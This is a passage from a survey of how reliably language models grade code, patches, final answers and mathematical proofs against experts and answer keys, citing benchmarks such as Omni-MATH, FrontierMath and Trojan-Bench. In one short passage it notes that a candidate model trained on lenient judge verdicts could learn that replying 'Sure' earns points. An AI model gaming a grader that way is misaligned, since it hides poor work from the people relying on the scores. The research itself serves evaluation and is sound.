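The low false positive rates depend on careful labelling. Mahmud started with 120 pairs and removed six in which the "buggy" module was logically correct and failed only because of how the simulator handled timing. Those six pairs accounted for half of the apparent missed bugs. The rates also depend on the kind of bug. On 42 designs that had both a real bug written by a model and an artificial one, the twelve judges together missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 artificial ones.

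### Lenient in one study, harsh in another

Most of the 14 judges in the National University of Singapore study, described earlier, made the opposite mistake. They accepted nearly all of the valid feedback but also most of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues call this an agreeableness bias. However, the judges were assessing comments meant to help students fix 366 programs known to be buggy, not deciding whether the programs were correct.

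Differences between generations of models can't explain the contrast, because GPT-4.1 was tested in both the Singapore study and the Verilog study. It rejected 59% of the correct Verilog modules and accepted only 2% of the buggy ones. In the Singapore study, no judge rejected more than about 16% of the valid feedback or 54% of the invalid feedback, so GPT-4.1 must have been much more lenient there. Newer models often make fewer mistakes on the same task. GPT-5.4 rejected half as many correct Verilog modules as GPT-4.1, and Farrag's judges rejected about a third as many programs as Jin and Chen's when scored the same way, though other settings also differed.

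The wording of the request matters, but probably not enough to explain the difference between the studies. Asking for an explanation and a fix raised Farrag's audited false negative rate by about five points. Mahmud found a larger effect from letting judges reason before giving a verdict. The standard prompt asked for the verdict first, and in one case Gemma 4 answered "correct" and then explained why the module was buggy. When Mahmud put the reasoning first and told judges to trace the code step by step, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86%. If it missed the same share of bugs as before, it would have rejected about 26% of the correct modules, a larger share than any judge in the Singapore study rejected of the valid feedback.

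A more likely explanation is that the judges were assessing different things. A judge can reject a program over a single objection, even a mistaken one. When a program is known to be faulty, a comment that points out a problem in it is already plausible, and to reject the comment the judge has to show that the problem isn't there. The Singapore annotators also counted optional improvements and unnecessary explanations of the code as valid feedback. None of these studies varied the task while keeping everything else the same, so this remains a hypothesis.

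Only 7.5% of the feedback in Singapore was invalid, whereas half of the Verilog modules were buggy. A judge that sees one item at a time has no information about the share of wrong items, so that share should affect its overall accuracy but not its separate error rates on correct and wrong items. With GPT-4.1's error rates from the Verilog study, a judge would be right on 70% of a balanced set but only 45% of a set with Singapore's share of wrong items.

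The difficulty of the bugs probably matters as well. Most of the buggy Verilog came from Qwen2.5-Coder, an older family of open models, while the programs in CodeJudgeBench came from stronger models and were much harder to judge. The 3.5% false positive rate on the Verilog modules may not hold for code written by the best current models.

The right way to correct a judge depends on whether it tends to accept too much or reject too much. Jain and colleagues improved their results by marking feedback invalid whenever at least 4 of the 14 judges rejected it. This caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% for a majority vote, and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. With judges as harsh as many of those in the Verilog study, the same rule would reject even more correct code.

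### Patches judged against an edited rubric

Someone still has to decide whether a patch that passes its tests solves the problem. In a study at Google, *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that engineers often disagreed. When three engineers assessed 52 patches, each using rubrics they had written themselves, their agreement was low (kappa 0.31). Three other engineers who shared one rubric for each bug reached 0.66.

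The researchers therefore gave the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a rubric for each bug. The model drafted each rubric from the bug report and the correct fix, stating the cause of the bug and what a valid patch must do. One engineer then edited the draft and another checked the changes. Of 50 drafts, 44 needed editing, mostly to delete requirements. Some drafts required unnecessary tests or comments, and others would have ruled out any patch that did not closely resemble the original fix.

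The judge was tested on 115 patches for 48 bugs. Each patch had passed the test that exposed its bug. Three engineers labelled each patch using the edited rubric and discussed any disagreements. They found 44 patches valid and 71 invalid. The counts below are calculated from the published scores.

| What the judge was given | Valid patches rejected | Invalid patches accepted | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
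| The correct fix | 7 of 44 | 29 of 71 | 0.39 |
| The unedited rubric | 15 of 44 | 19 of 71 | 0.38 |
| The edited rubric | 3 of 44 | 22 of 71 | 0.57 |

Editing the rubrics mainly stopped the judge from rejecting valid patches. Precision rose from 0.60 to 0.65 only because the judge accepted twelve more valid patches than before. Shi and colleagues credit the edits with correcting errors that had led the judge to accept invalid patches, but it accepted three more of those as well.

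The engineers had at first disagreed on 14 of the 22 invalid patches the judge accepted. On the 81 patches where all three had agreed from the start, kappa was 0.75. The engineers used the same rubric as the judge to create the gold labels, so these scores measure how well the judge applied the rubric, not whether the rubric was reasonable.

Shi and colleagues also ran the judge on all 504 patches that had passed the tests, out of 1,000 generated for the original 50 bugs. It rejected 219 of them. In 27% of the rejections, the judge's reason was that the patch did not address the cause of the bug, for example because it only suppressed the error message. In 61%, the reason was that the patch broke a requirement in the rubric, often one about coding style or design. Some of those patches may have fixed the bug.

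## Final answers compared with an answer key

The engineers at Google wrote rubrics for their judge because a bug can have many valid fixes. But many questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge have one short answer, such as a number, a name or a formula. A judge with an answer key only needs to decide whether the candidate's answer means the same thing as the one in the key. By 2026, good judges almost always got this right in mathematics, and audits were finding that many of the remaining mistakes were in the questions and keys.

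### What a key leaves to the judge

There are 92 ways to place eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. Finding this number takes a long search, but a judge with 92 in its answer key can immediately reject an answer of 96. An expert's answer helped the finance judges in the same way on questions they had failed. However, as with JudgeBench's knowledge questions, a candidate that reaches 92 by faulty reasoning gets full credit.

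Matching is harder when a correct answer looks different from the key. One problem in PHYBench, a set of physics questions, is to find the tension in a rope around three balls of weight P, with a fourth ball resting on top. GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6), and the key gives √6P/18. Multiplying the top and bottom of the first expression by √6 gives the second, but PHYBench's scoring program gave the answer no credit. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports this case from an audit of six physics benchmarks by faculty and graduate researchers, most of them at Yale.

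Some equivalences are difficult even for experts. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge*, describe a problem where the judge had to compare these two expressions:

- n(n + 1)/3, rounded up to a whole number
- the sum of min(n + 1 − i, 2i − 1) for i from 1 to n

For n = 4, the first is 20/3 rounded up, or 7, and the second is 1 + 3 + 2 + 1, also 7. They are equal for every n, and two mathematicians used several language models to prove it.

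Grading partial answers requires a rule as well as a key. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about the five Tudor monarchs, excluding Lady Jane Grey. The key lists Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward VI, Mary I and Elizabeth I. The paper counts "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" as wrong because it is not specific enough. Many quizmasters would accept that answer, so two careful judges could both read the key correctly and still disagree.

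An ambiguous question can lead to a wrong verdict even if the comparison with the key is perfect. A problem in CritPt, another physics benchmark, asked for the lowest energy of a magnetic system without stating whether its formula used Pauli matrices or spin operators, which are half as large. Each term multiplies two of them, so the two readings give energies that differ by a factor of four. A correct calculation would be marked wrong if it used a different reading from the answer key. The auditors fixed the question by writing out the formula.

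Some researchers ask for numbers so that they don't need a judge. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, many of which naturally have a formula as their answer. To avoid errors by a model judge, the researchers specified values for the quantities in the formula and asked the candidates for the numerical result. For example, one problem asks for the rate at which axions, hypothetical particles, turn into light inside a material, and gives values such as the axion's mass and speed. Asking for a number removes the need to check whether two formulas are equivalent, but the questions can still be ambiguous. After the final runs, the researchers found that two questions had not fully specified their conventions, and they changed the key to allow for the conventions the candidates had chosen.

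### Early judges and dummy answers

Thakur and colleagues chose an easy task so that they could attribute any disagreement to the judges. Nine models answered 400 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with lists of acceptable answers. Thirteen judges (eleven language models and two simple text-matching rules) then used these lists to mark the answers right or wrong.

Humans found the task easy. On a sample of 1,200 answers, three people agreed with the majority verdict 98.5% of the time on average. Their Scott's pi, an agreement measure similar to Cohen's kappa, was 0.96. The best judges, GPT-4 Turbo and two Llama models with 70 billion parameters, reached 0.87 to 0.88. Even these judges gave some candidates scores that differed from the human score by up to 5 points.

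Weaker judges could still rank the candidates well. One text-matching rule, which accepts any response that contains an answer from the key, had a pi of only 0.64. Its ranking of the nine candidates still correlated at 0.99 with the human ranking, because its mistakes affected the candidates in similar ways.

GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98% of the answers that named a wrong person or thing, but only 34% of those that were not specific enough, like the list of Tudors. The researchers also estimated how lenient each judge was by assuming that it gives the right verdict on a certain share of answers and marks a fixed share of the rest "correct". These shares were 87% and 69% for GPT-4 Turbo, which implies that it accepted about 9% of wrong answers and rejected about 4% of right ones. They were 66% and 99% for Llama 2 70B, which implies that it accepted about a third of wrong answers and rejected almost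 no right ones.

Several judges, including Llama 2 70B, also marked many replies correct when a dummy candidate always answered "Yes" or always answered "Sure". Most judges did better when the dummy repeated the question. Thakur and colleagues suggest that a reply unrelated to the question may lead a judge to grade the answer in the key instead, but they did not test this explanation. Some judges also rejected answers copied word for word from the key.

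A test that uses only plausible answers would miss this weakness. The weakness matters most when someone uses a judge's verdicts to train a candidate, since the candidate could learn that "Sure" earns points.

### 54 judges and three human raters

A year later, many models graded about as consistently as people. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 models with three trained annotators on 1,994 answers. The questions came from six datasets, some based on company documents and technical manuals, and each question had a reference answer. The annotators gave 1 point for a full answer, 0.5 for a partial one and 0 for an answer that failed or contradicted the facts.

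Pairs of annotators had an average kappa of 0.80. The best judge, Mixtral 8x22B, had an average kappa of 0.81 with the annotators, and the weakest, a Llama model with one billion parameters, had about 0. Han and colleagues placed 27 models in their top tier because these models agreed with the annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other, or slightly better. The cut-off depends on how much agreement varied among just three pairs of annotators, so a model just below it may be no worse than one just above.

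Four of the 27 judges agreed with the annotators unusually well. Han and colleagues leave open whether these judges were more reliable than a single person or were missing subtleties that people reasonably disagree about. If judges and annotators made mistakes independently, higher agreement would mean fewer mistakes, but a difference of 0.01 in kappa is too small to conclude much from.

The ranking does not follow general ability. The chat version of GPT-5 had a kappa of 0.72, below the 0.81 of Llama 3 70B, a much older model. This is probably because kappa here depends on whether a judge separates full, partial and no credit where the annotators did. Han and colleagues illustrate the effect with an imaginary judge that always scores 0.3 points too low. Its scores would correlate at 0.95 with the human scores, but its kappa would be 0.45.

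### From a parser to a judge

Mathematicians usually give no partial credit for a final answer, which makes grading clearer. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes MathArena, a platform that tests models on research mathematics. One of its benchmarks, ArXivMath, takes questions with a single final answer from newly published papers. MathArena originally graded the answers with a parser based on SymPy, an algebra program that can recognize many equivalent expressions. As the questions got harder, the parser failed more often and people had to intervene.

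In August 2026, MathArena replaced the parser with a judge model. On responses to all earlier editions, the judge agreed with the established label 99.65% of the time. For a model that answers each of the August edition's 57 questions once, that rate implies about one disagreement every five editions. Disagreements could be more common on new questions, since the earlier ones were easier and their answers were probably simpler to compare.

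The physics audit also suggests that model judges are better than parsers at this task. For four of the six benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues examined the questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong and attributed each failure to the model, the grader or the benchmark. The table groups these four benchmarks by type of grader.

| Type of grader | Questions examined | Fault in the question or key | Grader's mistake | Model's mistake |
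|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules (PHYBench, PRISM-Physics) | 130 | 39 | 88 | 3 |
| Judge model used for some or all answers (HLE-Physics, UGPhysics) | 120 | 104 | 7 | 9 |

The benchmarks differ in other ways, but the gap between 88 mistakes and 7 is large. When a judge model did the grading, most of the apparent failures came from faulty questions and answer keys.

### Judging claims that are known to be false

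Comparing final answers does not test whether a proof is valid, which is much harder to judge. BrokenArXiv, another MathArena benchmark, avoids that difficulty by asking candidate models to prove claims known to be false. Since August 2026, the claims have come from recent papers that disprove a conjecture or overturn another earlier expectation. A model extracts the refuted claim, a second pass independently derives a refutation, and a person reviews the result.

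One question asks the candidate to try to prove that there is a finite nonabelian group with an odd number of elements and a probability of exactly 1/17 that two elements chosen at random commute. Two elements commute if combining them in either order gives the same result, and a group is nonabelian if some of its elements don't commute with each other. No group meets all these conditions, so any claimed proof is wrong. The judge only has to classify what the response asserts, without finding the error in the proof.

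| Points | What the candidate does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Claims to have proved the statement |
| 1 | Proves a different statement without admitting the change |
| 2 | Admits changing the statement, leaving a gap or being unable to prove it |
| 3 | Points out that the statement is false |

A candidate that always answered that it couldn't find a proof would therefore get two thirds of the points. Altered statements are probably the hardest cases for the judge. For example, a candidate may add an assumption and call it "standard", and the judge has to detect that this changes the claim. If the altered statement still contradicts the paper, the candidate gets at most 1 point.

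On 100 randomly chosen responses, the judge agreed with a human annotator on 95. Rechecking the other five showed that the human was wrong on three. If the 95 shared verdicts were all correct, the judge was correct on 98 responses and the human on 97. Three other judge models each gave the same verdict as the original judge on at least 96.9% of responses.

The method depends on the claim being false. If the paper were wrong about this, a candidate with a valid proof would get 0 points even though the judge had classified the response correctly.

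### The Omni-MATH audit

Omni-MATH is a set of 4,428 problems, most of them from mathematics competitions. In January 2026, Ballon and colleagues published a revised version after a mathematician had read through every problem twice. They edited 647 problems, or 14.6%, to repair the typesetting or add missing information. They also tagged 247 that a judge could not grade fairly by comparing answers. Some of these have more than one tag:

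- **Proofs (115 problems).** The key often contains only something like "Yes, proven", so a judge has nothing to compare the proof with.
- **Images (61 problems).** The original problem came with a figure, which was usually missing. GPT-5 replied to 28 of these that it didn't have enough information. The researchers confirmed this, but one judge marked all 28 replies wrong and the other marked 27 wrong.
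- **Estimates (54 problems).** The competition awarded points for getting close. One of GPT-5's estimates deserved 18.44 points out of 20, but the judge marked it wrong.
- **Unusable problems (25).** One asks for the smallest positive integer that appears in none of the problems at a certain competition. GPT-5 answered correctly without seeing the other problems, which suggests that they were in its training data.

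The researchers then had five models answer the remaining 4,181 problems and graded the answers with two judges, GPT-5 mini and Omni-Judge, a model trained to grade this dataset. The judges disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, about 8%. Two mathematicians examined 100 of these disagreements and found that 14 came from faulty problems, of which 11 had a wrong or incomplete key and 3 had a badly posed question. Among the rest, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, usually because it misjudged whether two expressions were equivalent.

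If the sample is typical, Omni-Judge gave a wrong verdict on about 280 of GPT-5's answers, or nearly 7%. GPT-5's overall score was almost the same with either judge, so Omni-Judge must have wrongly accepted about as many answers as it wrongly rejected. But the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.2 changed substantially with the judge, and Gemini 3 Pro moved into first place when GPT-5 mini graded the answers. For all five candidates, the two judges differed most on the hardest problems.

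When the answer key is incomplete, a better judge can give a worse verdict. One problem with such a key asks for all pairs of positive integers m and n such that mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists only (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3). GPT-5 answered with every pair that satisfies m² + n² = 5(mn − 1), which is correct and includes pairs missing from the key. For example, when m = 9 and n = 2, m² + n² is 85 and mn − 1 is 17, and 85 = 5 × 17. GPT-5 mini, the better judge, rejected the answer because it was instructed to treat the key as correct. Omni-Judge accepted it, but for the wrong reasons.

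The mathematicians found these wrong keys only because the judges had disagreed. The audit didn't check keys systematically, so some keys for the remaining 4,181 problems are probably wrong too.

### The FrontierMath corrections

Answer keys written and reviewed by experts can also contain errors. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems from the research organization Epoch AI. Mathematicians wrote and reviewed the problems, and a program rather than a judge model checks the answers. Epoch AI estimated in the original release that 7% of the problems were faulty, according to its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. When reviewers rechecked a random sample for Epoch AI, they found errors in about 1 problem in 20.

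The true share was much higher. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were valid and began a full human review. It published the outcome on 12 June in the changelog of *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

| | Problems before | Revised | Removed | Share with errors |
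|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 (the hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

If 42% of the problems were faulty from the start, the earlier second reviews caught only about one faulty problem in eight. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as small but critical, which may be why reviewers missed them. Every model scored higher on the corrected version, and the ranking stayed similar.

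Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes smaller corrections made in January 2026. A fault in the grading program had kept GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2 from getting credit for correct answers to one problem. Tier 4 had only 48 private problems, so each was worth about two percentage points. A public problem was also worded incorrectly, and several models had correctly solved it as written rather than as its author intended.

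### When a candidate disagrees with the key

A strong model's answers can expose errors in the answer key that reviewers missed. In the theoretical physics test, Chandra and colleagues at first thought that GPT-6 Astra had got several problems wrong. The experts who had supplied those problems then re-examined them and found subtle errors in their own solutions. After they corrected these errors, GPT-6 Astra's answers to all of those problems matched the solutions, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

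A candidate's disagreement with a key doesn't prove that the candidate is right. In *Benchmarks in Leipzig*, Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues (2026) describe 100 research-level questions by 49 mathematicians. After a language model flagged 16 possible problems, they revised 12 questions and removed 3 others. They corrected four more answers during later testing. Three of these matched GPT-5.5 Pro's answers, but the fourth differed from both the old key and the model's answer.

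Checking only the questions that a candidate fails favours that candidate, just as re-checking only disputed labels favoured GPT-4 and PaLM 2. In the physics audit, experts removed 86 faulty questions from the 202 in HLE-Physics, all of which GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in a separate set of runs. The model's score rose from 47% to 79% on the remaining 116. Removing 86 questions that a candidate always fails would by itself raise a score of 47% to about 82%. The removals were justified, but the audit left in any faulty question on which GPT-5.6 Sol's answer matched the key.

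### How a faulty key distorts scores

Suppose a test has 100 questions and the key is wrong on 10 of them. A strong candidate answers all 100 correctly. A weaker one answers 80 correctly, and on 8 of the 10 questions with a wrong key, it gives the same wrong answer as the key.

| | Strong candidate | Weaker candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers where the key is right (90 questions) | 90 | 78 |
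| Right answers where the key is wrong (10 questions) | 10 | 2 |
| Wrong answers that match a wrong key | 0 | 8 |
| True score | 100% | 80% |
| Score according to the key | 90% | 86% |

The true gap of 20 points shrinks to 4. The weaker candidate gave 8 wrong answers that matched a wrong key. If they had not matched, it would have scored 78% and the gap would have been 12 points. The wrong keys alone therefore cause half of the 16-point loss, and the errors the candidate shares with the key cause the other half.

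Suppose two judges grade these 200 answers, and researchers use the key to produce the gold labels. The first judge always follows the key, so it scores 100% even though 20 of its verdicts are wrong. The second always gives the true verdict, even when the key is wrong, so it disagrees with 20 gold labels and scores 90%.

Mislabelled answers distort the second judge's measured false positive rate more than its measured accuracy, as they generally do. The judge accepts 12 of the 24 answers that the key marks wrong, so that rate is 50% instead of zero.

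The example also helps explain why some keys were corrected only after models improved. If the researchers re-examine every answer that doesn't match the key, they find all 10 faulty keys from the strong candidate's answers but only 2 from the weaker candidate's, mixed in with 12 questions that it really got wrong.

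## Mathematical proofs graded against experts

A judge with an answer key can confirm a final answer without reading the reasoning, which is sometimes wrong. Dekoninck and colleagues had experts read full solutions to competition problems whose final answers were right. Requiring a valid proof as well as the right answer lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 8% and o3's by almost 30%. Many other problems ask only for a proof, so there is no final answer to check. By late 2025, the best judges agreed with experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other on whether a proof was correct. They were much worse at giving a proof the same grade as an expert.

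A single wrong step can make a proof invalid. In one proof from 2025, the model DeepSeek-R1 had to show that a certain sum, X, is at least 2. It correctly showed that X ≥ 3 − S/3 for another quantity S, and that S ≥ 3, then concluded that X ≥ 2. That doesn't follow, because 3 − S/3 gets smaller as S grows. If S is 6, for example, the first inequality only shows that X is at least 1. A judge has to notice this one reversed inequality among several lines of correct algebra.

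### How experts labelled 5,062 proofs

The Open Proof Corpus, which supplied the earlier estimate of how often experts make mistakes, contains 5,062 proofs by six models for 1,010 competition problems, mostly at high-school level. Thirteen people graded the proofs. All had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students, or reached the final stages of their country's selection for it. About 43% of the proofs are correct.

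Graders saw each proof without the name of the model that wrote it, and with an official solution if one existed. They marked the proof correct or incorrect and gave a reason. They could abstain if a proof was too convoluted or outside their expertise, which may have kept some of the hardest cases out of the collection. They could also flag a label as uncertain, and did so for less than 3% of the proofs.

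The guidelines required graders to mark a proof "correct" if it would earn at least 5 of the 7 points in a normal competition. Small calculation errors were acceptable if they were easy to fix, as were missing special cases if they were easy to prove. But graders had to reject a proof if it contained a step labelled trivial that wasn't immediately obvious, a pattern extended from a few examples without proof, or a cited theorem they couldn't quickly find online.

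After several hundred proofs, the graders also received a summary of each proof from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, with up to four possible flaws. o4-mini was instructed to flag anything doubtful but not to give a verdict. Graders reported that the summaries made them faster and better at finding errors. To test for bias, Dekoninck and colleagues compared how often o4-mini's own verdicts agreed with the graders' before and after the change. They found no significant difference, which makes a large effect unlikely. Still, a grader who relies on such a list may be less likely to notice a flaw that isn't on it, and other models may overlook the same flaw.

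### GPT-5 against the experts

The researchers tested the judges on 292 proofs. Each judge saw the problem, the proof and a version of the graders' guidelines, but no official solution.

| Judge | Accuracy, one verdict | Accuracy, majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.3% | 90.8% |
| Grok 4 | 88.3% | 89.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% | 88.1% |
| OPC-R1-8B, trained on the corpus | 83.8% | 88.1% |
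| o4-mini | 83.8% | 85.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.4% | 60.8% |
| Guessing, but rejecting very short proofs | 53.2% | 53.2% |

GPT-5's 90.8% is almost the same as the 90.4% agreement between experts, but the experts' figure comes from a different set of proofs, the roughly 10% of the whole corpus that two experts graded. GPT-5's figure also combines five verdicts, while each expert gave only one. The margins of error are about three points, so the results don't show that either was better.

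Mistakes in the labels make GPT-5's true accuracy uncertain. One or two people graded each test proof, and the paper describes no further check of the test labels. If 5% of these labels are wrong, as the double-graded proofs suggest, GPT-5's true accuracy could range from 86%, if it repeated all of the graders' mistakes, to 96%, if it repeated none. It would be about 95% if GPT-5's mistakes were independent of the graders'.

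Three of the four judges in this comparison (o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro) were each the least accurate on the proofs they had written themselves. o3 judged 76.9% of its own proofs correctly, compared with 84.8% to 87.8% of those by three other models. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 91.6% of o3's proofs correctly, so they were not unusually hard to judge. Each figure is based on only about 50 proofs, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

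With five votes, the small model OPC-R1-8B scored 71.3% before training and 88.1% after training on 1,733 proofs labelled by experts. On 560 proofs from the Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, the same training raised its score only from 72.4% to 77.0%. Part of the larger gain may therefore have come from learning what these experts accept on the kind of problem it was trained on.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also did worse on the Putnam proofs, with 76.7%, while o4-mini scored 85.1% and GPT-5 84.0%. These scores are hard to compare with those in the table because a different share of the proofs was correct. About 83% of the Putnam proofs Gemini wrote were correct, for instance, and when most proofs are correct, a judge loses accuracy mainly by rejecting correct ones.

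### Grades out of seven

Competitions also give partial credit, usually on a scale from 0 to 7. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested whether a language model could give such grades. They used these tests to develop a version of Gemini that reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 IMO.

ProofAutoGrader is Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt that contains the problem, the candidate's proof, a reference solution and grading guidelines. Fourteen models each wrote proofs for 60 problems, and both ProofAutoGrader and human experts graded all 840 proofs. The models' average grades from ProofAutoGrader and from the experts had a correlation of 0.96 on the 30 easier problems and 0.93 on the 30 harder ones.

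The second correlation depends heavily on one model. On the harder problems, experts gave the gold-medal version of Gemini 65.7% of the points, while the next-best model got 37.6% and the other twelve got less than 25%. The top model accounts for about 60% of the variance in the fourteen scores, so a grader that scored it well above the rest could get a high correlation even if it ranked the weaker models poorly. Across 170 internal Google systems, the correlation on the harder problems was 0.87, which is probably a better guide.

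On individual proofs, ProofAutoGrader most often confused "incorrect" with "partial". These labels are worth 0 points and 1 point in the simplified grading scheme, so confusing them barely affects a model's average. More seriously, the grader sometimes missed errors in a proof's overall logic or penalized a correct but unconventional approach too heavily. Luong and colleagues recommend using it alongside human graders and based their own main results on human grades.

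They also built IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 proofs with expert grades, to test judges one proof at a time. A judge sees only the problem and the proof, and it must choose one of four labels:

| Label | Expert's grade | Points used to measure the judge's error |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7 | 7 |
| Almost | 4 to 6 | 6 |
| Partial | 1 to 3 | 1 |
| Incorrect | 0 | 0 |

The four labels are about equally common, so guessing would score about 25%. The best judge, o3, labeled 54.0% of the proofs correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model behind ProofAutoGrader, scored 44.3%.

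Confusing "correct" with "almost" lowers accuracy as much as confusing "correct" with "incorrect", so Luong and colleagues also measured how far each judge was from the expert's grade on average. The gold-medal version of Gemini had the smallest error, 18.4% of the scale or about 1.3 points, although it was less accurate than o3. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average error was about 2.1 points. Even a perfect judge would have an error of 3.9%, because judges could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7 points.

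### Proofs with planted errors

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in correct solutions to test judges more precisely. They started with the reference solutions and marking schemes for the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. For each new proof, they chose a target grade at random and damaged the steps worth the points to be deducted. Some changes left a gap in the argument, while others misapplied a theorem or introduced a small calculation error. The resulting benchmark, Trojan-Bench, has 48 proofs, a few of which contain no error.

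Two experts graded the proofs separately. They gave the same grade 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.76. No judge model reached a kappa of 0.70, a level that is acceptable under some guidance on automated scoring in education. This held even when the judges had a reference solution and a marking scheme and took the most common of 16 grades. Without this help, the highest kappa was 0.53.

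The table gives the average results for single grades. A positive number in the third column means that the judge was too generous.

| Judge | Kappa with reference and marking scheme | Average grading error, same condition | Kappa with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, with reasoning | 0.63 | −0.6 points | 0.40 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | +1.0 | 0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, better of two settings | 0.51 | +1.2 | 0.50 |
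| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.47 | +1.4 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.42 | +1.5 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, without reasoning | 0.23 | +2.1 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | +3.1 | 0.04 |

Extra information helped most judges, but GPT-5 mini did slightly better without it. Ospanov and colleagues found that smaller models often failed to follow the reference solution and made up parts of their assessment.

Giving judges the reference solution and marking scheme also made them more generous. The average grades from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two DeepSeek models rose by 0.8 to 4.9 points, depending on the model and its settings. One possible reason is that a damaged copy of the reference solution still looks much like the original, so a judge that mostly compares the two may miss the damage. Another is that a marking scheme includes credit for partial progress, while a judge without one may give a flawed proof very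 little credit. The judges received the reference and the marking scheme together, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

There are only 48 proofs, so small differences in kappa may be due to chance. The best judge's score is not far below the experts', so the comparison is stronger evidence against the weaker judges than against the best one.

The researchers also tried another grading method, MABGrader. The judge writes a defence of every grade from 0 to 7, then rates how fair these defences are over 16 rounds, returning more often to grades that look promising or that it has rated only a few times. Gemini 3 Pro's kappa was 0.45 with a majority of 16 ordinary grades and 0.63 with MABGrader. The kappa of Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, rose from 0.30 to 0.57, but DeepSeek V4 Flash gained only 0.02. The method needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, so it can't help with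 a new theorem that has neither.

### Why a correlation of 0.96 can coexist with poor single grades

ProofAutoGrader's high correlations are for averages over 30 problems, where many of its mistakes cancel out. Suppose its grades have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. The error in a 30-problem average then has a standard deviation of 2/√30, or about 0.4 points. Across the fourteen models, the average human grade on the easier problems has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. The correlation between the two sets of averages would therefore be about 0.98, even though ProofAutoGrader would often misgrade a single proof by two or more points.

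Unlike kappa, a correlation is also unaffected by errors that shift every candidate's score equally, such as those of the imaginary judge that always scored 0.3 points too low. Most of the judges in the Trojan-Bench table scored at least a point too high.

The planted errors probably made the task harder too. A model that can't solve an olympiad problem often makes little real progress, so its proof deserves close to 0 points. On the harder problems in Luong and colleagues' test, most models got less than a quarter of the points. In Trojan-Bench, however, most of a proof may be correct, and the judge has to find the errors and decide how many points to deduct. A further test suggests that the source of the errors matters, since the judges' kappas were 0.07 higher on average when Claude Opus 4.6, rather than people, planted them.

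Ospanov and colleagues also tested ProofAutoGrader's prompt with newer models. Gemini 3 Pro reached a kappa of 0.42 and DeepSeek V4 Flash 0.52, slightly lower than with two other prompts. In a separate test with another prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that ProofAutoGrader uses, scored between 0.46 and 0.52 depending on its settings. So neither the prompt nor the model is enough to grade single proofs of this kind reliably. No one has yet calculated both measures on the same proofs, which would show how much of the difference comes from averaging and how much from the planted errors.

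The best judges of late 2026 may do better than either study suggests. Luong and colleagues tested models from 2025. Ospanov and colleagues included some newer models, but not GPT-6 Astra, and they left out Claude Opus 4.6 because it had written some of their data.

### Open models as proof judges

Naik and colleagues asked language models whether a proof was completely correct, which is easier than choosing among four labels or eight grades. The proofs came from IMO-GradingBench and two similar collections, and only those with full marks counted as correct. The models saw the problem and the proof but no reference solution. Averaged over three prompts, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B, a fairly small open model, to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

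The standard here is stricter than in the Open Proof Corpus, where a proof worth 5 points counts as correct. About a quarter of the proofs in IMO-GradingBench received 4 to 6 points, and a judge had to reject all of these, even those with only a minor flaw. Some of the judges' apparent mistakes may therefore be disagreements about how serious a flaw is.

The open models' main weakness was accepting flawed proofs. On average, their false positive rate was 13.3 points higher than that of the leading commercial models, while their false negative rate differed by only 1.1 points. They were also less consistent. When Naik and colleagues asked for each verdict three times, the share of proofs that got the same verdict every time was up to 25 points lower for open models.

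Judges often repeated a proof's faulty reasoning and accepted the proof. They also often identified a missing justification, supplied one themselves and treated the proof as complete. The researchers turned this second mistake into a test by instructing the judge to repair the proof first and to reject it if the repair was more than trivial.

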